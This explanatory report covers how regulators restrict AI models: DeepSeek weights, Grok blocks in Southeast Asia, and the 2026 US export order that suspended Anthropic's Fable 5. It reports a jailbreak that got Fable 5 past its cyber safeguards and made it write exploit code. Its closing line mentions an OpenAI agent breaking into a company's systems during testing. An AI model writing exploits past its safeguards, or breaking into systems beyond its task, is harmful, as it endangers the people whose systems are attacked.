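In Germany, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's notice covered only the app and its transfers to China. The federal and state data protection authorities addressed installing a model in their joint advice, *Empfehlungen zum Einsatz von KI-Anwendungen von Anbietern außerhalb der Europäischen Union*. They told organisations to make sure beforehand that no personal data can leak out, for example by using a separate, secured computer system. They evidently regarded local use as acceptable with precautions.

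Other warnings did not clearly separate the model from the chatbot. Lower Saxony's commissioner, LfD Niedersachsen (2025), warned about "DeepSeek R1", which was freely accessible online, but relied on the privacy policy of DeepSeek's own service. *DeepSeek and data protection* (2025), from Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD, noted that people could get the model through Hugging Face, then warned that DeepSeek might record their prompts. Someone who read only these warnings might have avoided running a downloaded copy, which need not send their data to anyone.

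### Legal powers over published weights

Whether the GDPR applies to a file of weights depends on whether the file contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority, HmbBfDI (2024), argued that language models contain none, so merely storing one is not processing and nobody can demand the correction or deletion of the model itself. On this view, the GDPR covers only a running system's inputs and outputs. The German federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), pointed out that models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word, which is hard to reconcile with that view. The EDPB had said in a December 2024 opinion that the answer varies by model, and that an authority may in some cases order a company to delete a model it developed unlawfully.

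South Korea used a power of this kind in the Kakao Pay case, when it ordered the Chinese payment company Alipay to erase an algorithm built on the data of 40 million people, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. But Alipay was using the algorithm in its own business. If DeepSeek fully complied with a deletion order, copies of R1 uploaded by other people would still be on Hugging Face.

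The EU's AI Act comes closer to a power of recall, because Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to LfD Niedersachsen's *FAQ Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2026. A request under Article 93 could end official downloads and perhaps deter businesses from using the model, but it would not remove existing copies.

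American export law has not restricted model weights once they are published. A January 2025 rule restricted the export of weights from models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but exempted weights that were already public, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). The government never enforced the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Any American licensing scheme would also face a constitutional problem, because it is unclear whether weights count as speech. Vagle (2026) recommends in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that such a scheme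 include free-speech protections either way. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of October 2026, the United States had no general ban on these models and relied partly on procurement bans.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has acted against a site that hosts model weights. It found that Australians had downloaded models from Hugging Face and used them to make sexual images of children, including images of real children. eSafety (2026) explains that Australian standards may require a "model distribution platform" to keep and enforce rules against such use, respond to users' reports and take steps to deter offenders. Hugging Face changed its terms worldwide in late 2025 after the regulator raised its concerns. Everyone who uploads a model must now take steps to limit its misuse for child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material,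 and Hugging Face must act when it learns of a breach. If it doesn't, eSafety can seek penalties of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars.

The regulator got this result through talks and the threat of a fine. The law also targets particular illegal material, so it cannot be used to remove a general model such as R1 because of how DeepSeek's website treats its users. The law works best against models whose main purpose is to produce abusive images, since a host can recognise them from their descriptions and removing them would affect few lawful users.

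European regulators may follow. In July 2026 the European Commission said it was examining a research report containing allegations that Hugging Face gave access to tools for making such images, and pointed to the Digital Services Act and the AI Act (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). Removing a model from Hugging Face would make it harder for newcomers to find, much as removing an app from a store does. Unlike an installed app, though, a downloaded model doesn't need its maker's servers to run.

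## Ordering internet providers to block: Grok in Southeast Asia

When DeepSeek left its website open to Italians, no law let the Garante make internet providers block it. Authorities in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines did have that power, and in January 2026 all three ordered providers to block Grok. Users had been giving Grok photos of real people, including children, and getting back nude or nearly nude versions, a practice that RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, calls "digital undressing". Much of this happened on X, Elon Musk's social network, where anyone can use Grok by mentioning it in a post.

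### Three blocks in a week

Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced an investigation into Grok on 7 January and suspended access to it three days later. Digital Policy Alert's *Indonesia* gives the legal basis as a 2020 ministerial regulation. Article 9 requires online services to make sure their systems do not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited material. Because the article covers facilitation, the ministry could act against the tool instead of pursuing one image at a time. Alexander Sabar, a senior ministry official, said Grok had no effective safeguards against pornographic images made from photos of Indonesians, according to Fortune (2026). xAI sent an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies", when the Associated Press asked it for comment.

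The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) wrote to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January. According to SoyaCincau (2026), X's replies relied mainly on users reporting harmful images after they appeared, which the commission considered inadequate for a risk that came from the tool's design. On 11 January it directed internet providers to block Grok.

In the Philippines, information technology secretary Henry Aguda announced a block on 15 January. The next day, his ministry and the government's cybercrime centre asked the National Telecommunications Commission (NTC) to impose it within 24 hours, according to SunStar's *DICT blocks AI Chatbot 'Grok' over sexually explicit deepfakes* (2026). X had by then announced limits on Grok, but Renato Paraiso, who ran the cybercrime centre, said, "We cannot make decisions based on announcements" (AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Philippines plans to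 ban Grok 'by tonight' over deepfakes*).

SunStar's article also lists South Korea, the United Kingdom, France and the European Union, incorrectly, as having banned Grok. GMA News' *CICC to lift ban on Grok following talks with developer xAI* correctly calls the Philippines the third country to ban it and says the United Kingdom and Australia had opened inquiries.

| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines |
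|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs | Communications and Multimedia Commission | National Telecommunications Commission, at the request of the ministry and the cybercrime centre |
| Law cited | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, Article 9 | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, including section 233; Online Safety Act 2025 | Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 |
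| Start of block | 10 January | 11 January | 16 January |
| Return | From 1 February, on conditions | 23 January | 21 January |
| What the company promised or reported | Stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter policies, a procedure for incidents | Confirmation that the required safeguards were in place | Removal of image manipulation, or tighter limits on it (accounts differ) |

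### How a block by address lookup works

To open a website, a browser needs the numerical address of the server behind the site's name. It gets this from a domain name system (DNS) lookup service, which the user's internet provider usually runs. To block a site, the provider changes the answer its service gives for that name. *DNS Hijacking in Malaysia* (Afifi, 2024) describes how the service may return nothing, a blank or wrong address, or the address of a server that shows a notice. The user's request never reaches the blocked site, so the block does not require the site owner's agreement. Aguda said he did not need to ask X's permission.

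Aguda told reporters that the ministry could not block Grok itself and that each internet provider would have to start the blocking, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *PH gov’t moves to block Grok as officials flag deepfake risks*.

Customers of Globe, a large Philippine provider, who tried to open the blocked Grok site got a browser warning that their connection was not private, according to BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk’s Grok AI* (2026). The browser had received a security certificate, which is a site's electronic proof of identity, from a Globe server with "forbiddenaccess" in its name. Because the certificate was not Grok's, the browser warned of a possible impostor. BitPinas had seen the same message when the NTC blocked unregistered cryptocurrency exchanges.

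A lookup block can also disable an app already installed on someone's phone, because the app has to find its server in the same way. Removing DeepSeek from the Korean app stores did not disable installed copies. But a lookup block applies to a whole domain name, so a provider cannot use it to turn off Grok's image editing and leave the rest of the chatbot running. People who used Grok to translate a letter or fix a program lost it too.

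### Grok inside X

X itself was the largest gap in the block. BitPinas reported that Grok's own website was blocked in the Philippines and that people could still use the chatbot through X, but also that users of X's phone app saw a "Connection Issue" notice when they tried the chatbot features. Both may be true if the app fetched some of what it needed from a blocked address while posts that mentioned Grok went through X's ordinary servers.

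Malaysia's communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, said the restriction covered only Grok, not all of X (Bernama's *Obscene Content* (2026)). But Grok's replies on X come from X's servers like any other post, so a lookup block cannot separate them from the rest. To cut off Grok on X without the company's help, a provider would have to block all of X.

The blocks were therefore poorly suited to the problem. ANTARA, Indonesia's state news agency, describes the misuse that led to the country's order as taking place on X. Blocking Grok's separate site stopped one way of making the images, but people could still see those already posted on X, and users in other countries could still make new ones of Indonesians, Malaysians and Filipinos.

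Lookup blocks also miss anyone whose device uses a lookup service other than the internet provider's, and anyone whose traffic leaves the country through a VPN. Malaysia had tried to close the first gap in 2024. Providers intercepted lookups that customers sent to Google's and Cloudflare's public services and answered them themselves, and by September some were also blocking encrypted lookups. According to Afifi, this disrupted hotel Wi-Fi and online exams, and after public protest the government suspended the plan on 8 September.

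### How many people got round the blocks

No monitoring group appears to have published measurements of the Grok blocks, so it is unclear how many providers complied or how quickly. The blocks probably worked much like those measured on other sites in Malaysia and the Philippines. Sinar Project, a Malaysian group that tracks censorship, used data from the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) to examine a block on a land-ownership website in March 2026. At least five providers were redirecting visitors to a server that the MCMC maintained (Sinar Project's *Internet Censorship Update* (2026)). For the Philippines, OONI's *iMAP State of Internet Censorship Report 2022* (2022) used data from 23 providers and confirmed blocks on 16 websites in the first half of that year, all done by tampering with lookups.

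The VPN company Proton VPN (2026) publishes a list of spikes in its sign-ups, by country. It counts a rise as a spike if sign-ups more than double, according to a passage from its 2025 report in beSpacific's *Censorship and repression*. The 2026 list has no entry for Indonesia, Malaysia or the Philippines in January, but it records a 320% rise in Egypt on 11 January, when several providers there reportedly blocked the chat service Discord.

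In September 2026, internet providers in the Philippines briefly restricted Discord after a 24-hour warning from the same cybercrime centre, and Proton's sign-ups there rose 270% above their usual level. The country's Grok block produced no rise large enough for Proton's list. Aguda had said that Grok had a fairly small following in the Philippines, behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its users could also switch to those rivals or open X, while people whose friends were all on Discord had no such substitute.

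Sign-ups could still have risen by 80% in January without appearing on Proton's list, and some people will have used another company's VPN or one they already had. But Proton, like AtlasVPN, benefits from publicising demand for VPNs, so a missing entry is more informative than a large number would be. When OpenAI closed ChatGPT in Italy, by contrast, AtlasVPN reported installs at up to five times their usual level.

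Elsewhere, Proton recorded rises in sign-ups of 120% in India when the government blocked the messaging app Telegram before an exam, 190% in Egypt over the gaming platform Roblox, and 60,000% in Gabon when the media regulator suspended social media during protests. The largest figures partly reflect small starting points, since a 60,000% rise in a country with ten sign-ups a day means only about 6,000 more. Google searches for VPNs also jumped in Indonesia after a ban on social media for under-16s took effect on 28 March 2026, though TechRadar's *VPN interest surges in Indonesia as under-16 social media ban takes effect* (2026) says that many of these people wanted to protect their data from age checks. Indonesians evidently knew about VPNs, so a lack of awareness is unlikely to explain why interest stayed low in January.

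### What xAI gave in return

The Philippine government was the first to restore access, five days after it had dismissed X's announcement. xAI had approached the authorities itself. Paraiso said the company had told his centre that Grok "will no longer use any content manipulation", which would mean no editing of photos at all. The ministry later described more limited changes in the Daily Tribune (2026): tighter limits on prompts about real people, stricter moderation and stronger enforcement of the rules for users. The government carried out a technical assessment before lifting the block, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026).

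In Malaysia, Fahmi met X's representatives on 21 January. The next day he told Parliament that people could no longer use Grok to make sexually explicit images (The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026)). He was relying on what the company had told him. The MCMC lifted the restriction on 23 January based on what it called an "initial confirmation" from X, and said it would keep monitoring (Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026)).

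Indonesia kept its block in place longest. On 26 January its minister, Meutya Hafid, told a parliamentary commission that Grok was still blocked while her ministry waited for proof of compliance, as The Star's *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance* (2026) reports. X then sent a letter setting out planned measures. Sabar called it "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision", and said the ministry would block Grok again if it found violations.

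It is hard to say how much the blocks contributed to these changes. X announced technical restrictions on images of real people in revealing clothing after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok but before the Philippines did. It was also facing investigations in Britain, Europe and California, and those markets probably mattered more to it. The blocks seem to have made X deal with the three governments directly. X had answered Malaysia's two written notices with replies that Fahmi called unsatisfactory, but ten days after the block its representatives met with him.

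### The censorship objection

The equipment and procedures that blocked Grok have also blocked journalism. OONI reports that in June 2022 the NTC ordered internet providers to block 26 websites, including the news sites Bulatlat and Pinoy Weekly, over alleged links to "communist-terrorist groups". Bulatlat won an injunction on 11 August, but its site came back only on 26 August, a day after Bulatlat asked the court to hold the NTC in contempt (Global Voices (2022)). In Malaysia, OONI's *The State of Internet Censorship in Malaysia* found lookup blocks on 39 websites, including news outlets and blogs that had covered the theft of money from the state investment fund 1MDB.

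Critics can accept that sexual deepfakes are harmful and still object to how governments order such blocks. Afifi wants Malaysia to publish its procedures and a list of blocked sites, with reasons, for public scrutiny. As far as their public statements show, none of the three governments obtained a court order before blocking Grok. The Philippine block is the most legally doubtful, because in 2014 the country's Supreme Court struck down the section of the Cybercrime Prevention Act that let the justice department block computer data without a judge's approval. The ministry relied instead on the Act's provisions on content offences and on the state's general duty to suppress crime.

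The governments replied that their measures were temporary and that the company could end them by fixing its product. Meutya's ministry called non-consensual sexual deepfakes "a serious violation of human rights, dignity, and the security of citizens". The MCMC called its restriction a preventive and proportionate measure while legal proceedings continued, and said it would talk to X if X could demonstrate compliance. Fortune (2026) quotes a similar argument that governments are losing patience with companies that release a product first and fix it later.

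This is a good answer to the charge that the governments wanted to silence anyone. They named a specific harm, and all three restored access within about three weeks. It answers the charge of overreach less well, because the blocks stopped every lawful use of Grok's site along with the unlawful one. The authority that imposes a block also decides when the company has done enough, and Bulatlat's readers had to wait for a judge to overrule the NTC.

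### Turkey's order against particular posts

Turkey had imposed a narrower block six months earlier. On 9 July 2025 an Ankara court blocked some of Grok's posts on X for insulting President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values. Yaman Akdeniz, a specialist in internet law, put the number of blocked posts at about 50, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). People in Turkey could still use the chatbot. A Turkish minister said there was no total ban on Grok yet (Media Selangor, *Turkey blocks X’s Grok content for alleged insults to Erdoğan, religious values*, 2025).

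Only X can hide a single post from people in Turkey. Traffic to X is encrypted, so an internet provider can see that a customer is visiting X but not which post the customer is reading. The authorities later ordered a block on Grok's entire X account under a national security law, but Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* reported that the account was still visible because X had not yet acted. The order did not affect the chatbot built into X.

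Blocking individual posts works better for a newspaper article than for a chatbot, which can write the same insult again for the next person who asks. Turkey had to order at least 12 more posts blocked, as Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* reports. The Turkish order took far less away from users than the Southeast Asian blocks, but its purpose was worse, because it protected a president from insult while the Southeast Asian blocks were meant to protect people whose photos strangers had altered to undress them.

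### China and the resellers

China has spent more than two decades making network blocks hard to avoid. Its Great Firewall works on the country's international connections as well as at individual providers. It forges answers to lookups that users send abroad, cuts connections to forbidden sites and scans for VPN traffic. David Peterson, who runs Proton's VPN business, said that Myanmar, Pakistan and some African countries had used the technology in the past couple of years (Malay Mail (2026)).

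Chinese authorities block ChatGPT, and OpenAI does not offer it in mainland China. In July 2024 OpenAI also began cutting off API traffic from China. Chinese users can still reach foreign models through resellers. A reseller holds API accounts that appear to belong to a customer in a permitted country, takes payment from users in China and passes their requests along. As with Snapchat's My AI, a block on OpenAI's addresses does not affect this traffic. Users cannot easily check which model generated the reply.

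The state can still take action against the people who run these services. Chinese police reportedly began questioning resellers in the summer of 2026, though there is little public evidence about these cases or how they ended.

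## Ordering the developer to withdraw a model: the US decision of June 2026

Withdrawing an American model also cuts off people who use it through resellers in China. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let foreigners use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone. It restored them on 1 July.

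### Amazon's report

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use AI to find and repair software weaknesses.

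Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon called administration officials about it on Thursday night, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and was selling access to Fable 5, so it had good commercial reasons to keep the model available.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, described a demonstration that had turned up "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". Anthropic's later account adds that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability, so Amazon's finding was a little more serious than Anthropic first made it sound. But Anthropic also tested at least eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5,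 and all of them could produce the exploit.

An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Fable without any safeguards would be much the same as Mythos, which lessens the apparent contradiction, but a narrow jailbreak like Amazon's doesn't remove all the safeguards. The official said the government had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, less than a day after Amazon's call.

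### What Lutnick ordered

The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. BIS had already used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

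Bloomberg obtained the letter, and News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints its report. The letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

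The wording combines a rule about places with a rule about people. On its face, the first part covers everyone outside the United States, including Americans on holiday. The second covers foreign persons inside the country, which in export law means people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, and companies incorporated abroad. An engineer in Seattle on a work visa could not use Fable 5, but a colleague with a green card could. The rule also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

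### From foreigners to everyone

Anthropic could have complied with the first rule by geoblocking every other country, much as OpenAI had geoblocked Italy. The second was much harder to comply with, because an IP address or payment card does not show a person's citizenship or immigration status. When a business buys access, Anthropic usually does not know which passports the business's employees hold.

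Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. With a few weeks' notice, it might have collected identity documents and kept some American customers, but Lutnick gave it none, and a mistake could have led to criminal penalties. In *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, Stanciuc (2026) calls the worldwide shutdown "the path of least resistance".

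The order therefore took the models away from Americans it did not mention. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some analysts at the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, lost access to Mythos 5. They may have kept earlier versions under previous arrangements.

### What stopped

Anthropic ended all public access to the two models. It removed Fable 5 from the Claude chatbot, the API, its tools for programming and office work, and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had offered one version of Fable 5 that Anthropic operated and another that ran within Amazon's own infrastructure (AWS, 2026). The withdrawal covered both, although Lutnick had written only to Anthropic.

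Products built on the model also lost access to it. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its programming assistant, on the day of the order. In 2023, by contrast, Italian programmers could still use Copilot when OpenAI closed ChatGPT to them.

Existing customers got no grace period. Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but few of them had probably come to depend on it in three days. GitHub was still rolling it out gradually, and business customers had to turn it on themselves. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

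Users could not regain access through a VPN, because the models were not available in any other country. Some use must have continued inside Anthropic, since the order did not bar its American staff from running the models. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 during the shutdown, and researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change.

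### What users turned to

The easiest substitute was another Claude model. GitHub's customers could pick Opus 4.8 from the same menu that had listed Fable 5. Neither Anthropic nor GitHub has said how many did so, and there are no public figures on how many switched to a competitor.

Much of the press coverage was about open-weight models, which a company can keep running whatever happens to their developer. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, saw an opportunity for the Chinese company Zhipu. Digital Today, citing CNBC, reported that businesses were reconsidering their dependence on closed models.

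The evidence that they switched is weak. 李 (2026), in *Anthropic Fable 5 的72小时后禁封，彻底引爆了开源AI？*, points out that models from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and MiniMax were among the most used that month on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. But the article appeared on 17 June, so more than half of the period it covers came before the shutdown. 李 also mentions that rising prices were pushing companies towards cheaper models. Yash Patel, who runs the AI company Applied Compute, said he had heard more interest in the past month than in the whole previous year, but most of that month also came before the order.

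Shares in Chinese open-weight developers rose sharply on the Monday after the shutdown. Investors evidently expected companies to switch to their models, but the rise is not evidence that companies had done so.

### Why so little got through

This order was more effective than the others for two reasons. Anthropic had never published the models' weights, so nobody outside the company could run a copy. Anthropic is also American, and its managers, offices and most of its prospects are within the government's reach. It therefore could not deny that the law applied to it, as DeepSeek had done with the Garante. The big cloud companies that also sold access were American too.

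Rozenshtein writes that the weights of a model served over an API never leave Anthropic's servers. This is not quite accurate, because Amazon also ran the model, but Amazon's customers did not receive the weights either. They sent prompts and received answers, and the companies running the model could cut off their access at any time.

The order shut down these two models but did much less to stop the behaviour in Amazon's report. Other models could also write the exploit, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models. If Anthropic's tests are right, someone who wanted that code could have got it throughout the shutdown from a model that no American order could recall. The government may have been more worried about what the models could do under a better jailbreak. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits weaknesses better than any other model and all but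 the most skilled human experts.

### The return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. Under it, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. This replaced a test of each person's nationality with a test of who employed them, which a provider can carry out in practice. Fable 5 remained restricted.

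The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access worldwide the next day. Lutnick confirmed the change on X (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5 came back more slowly, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

By Anthropic's own measurement, its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement made the product slightly less useful.

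Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It is unclear how much of this was a condition of the return. In his second letter, Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but gave no details. He reserved the right to change the licence requirements, and to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

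The official who spoke to Axios on 12 June had said the model must stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, which might take a few weeks. When Lutnick relaxed the order, he instead cited Anthropic's progress and safeguards.

### The government's case

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest defence of the order. According to Rozenshtein, he said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown a jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" usable. He added that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

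If the danger was as great as Sacks said, a fast order made sense, because attackers can use a new exploit within hours and a wrongly withdrawn model can go back online. But it is unclear how carefully anyone had checked the danger by Friday afternoon. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government makes its own assessments of such models, according to S&P Global (2026). He credited this work to CAISI. According to Anthropic, however, CAISI later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

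Kessler also confirmed that there had been no review by other departments, and said that this kind of letter did not require one.

### The objections

Anthropic called the order disproportionate. It argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, and that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the whole industry would have to stop releasing models. It said thousands of hours of testing before the launch, some of it by the US government, had found no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

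Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done under a law with a fair and open procedure. Its complaint about procedure is stronger than the similar one against the Garante in 2023. The Garante also acted before hearing from OpenAI, but it published its allegations and told the company how to challenge them. Lutnick sent a confidential letter that gave no reasons, and by that evening Anthropic had received only verbal evidence.

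Members of Congress raised related concerns. Representative Liccardo's office (2026) published an 18 June letter to the Commerce Department about how this new use of export controls would affect American AI companies. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

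Some critics suspected a political motive. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its blacklisting, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the new order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But the government relaxed the order within two weeks and had also been reviewing a new OpenAI model. At its request, OpenAI first released that model to a small group of partners, on the same day as Lutnick's second letter.

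### Whether using a model is an export

The most serious legal objection is that Anthropic was not exporting anything. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. This fits an employee who works directly with the model's weights, but a customer who types a question never sees them.

BIS had taken the view that using software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

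The government could reply in two ways. One is to point to distillation, in which a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, so that access gradually gives away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers this argument with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs, but giving a foreigner the running version does not count as a deemed export.

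The other reply is that some answers, such as instructions for building a cyberattack tool, are themselves controlled technology. This is more promising, but it would justify a rule about dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all use, and Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole. One of the two provisions he cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet he required a licence worldwide.

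Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful, and Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal". Other developers therefore have reason to cooperate with the government's voluntary testing scheme even if they think they would win in court.

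### Other powers to withdraw a model

The European Commission has a more clearly defined power to have a model withdrawn, under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act. It may first hold talks with the provider, and can make binding any promises the provider offers to reduce a serious risk. A provider that refuses to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 to withdraw a model since it gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. A withdrawal would cover only the EU market, so an American developer could comply by blocking access from the EU and keep the model available elsewhere.

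Florida has asked a court for an order against ChatGPT, which leaves the decision to a judge rather than to the state seeking the restriction.

Congress may also create a specific power to order such withdrawals. In July 2026, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI agent broke into a technology start-up's systems during testing, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).
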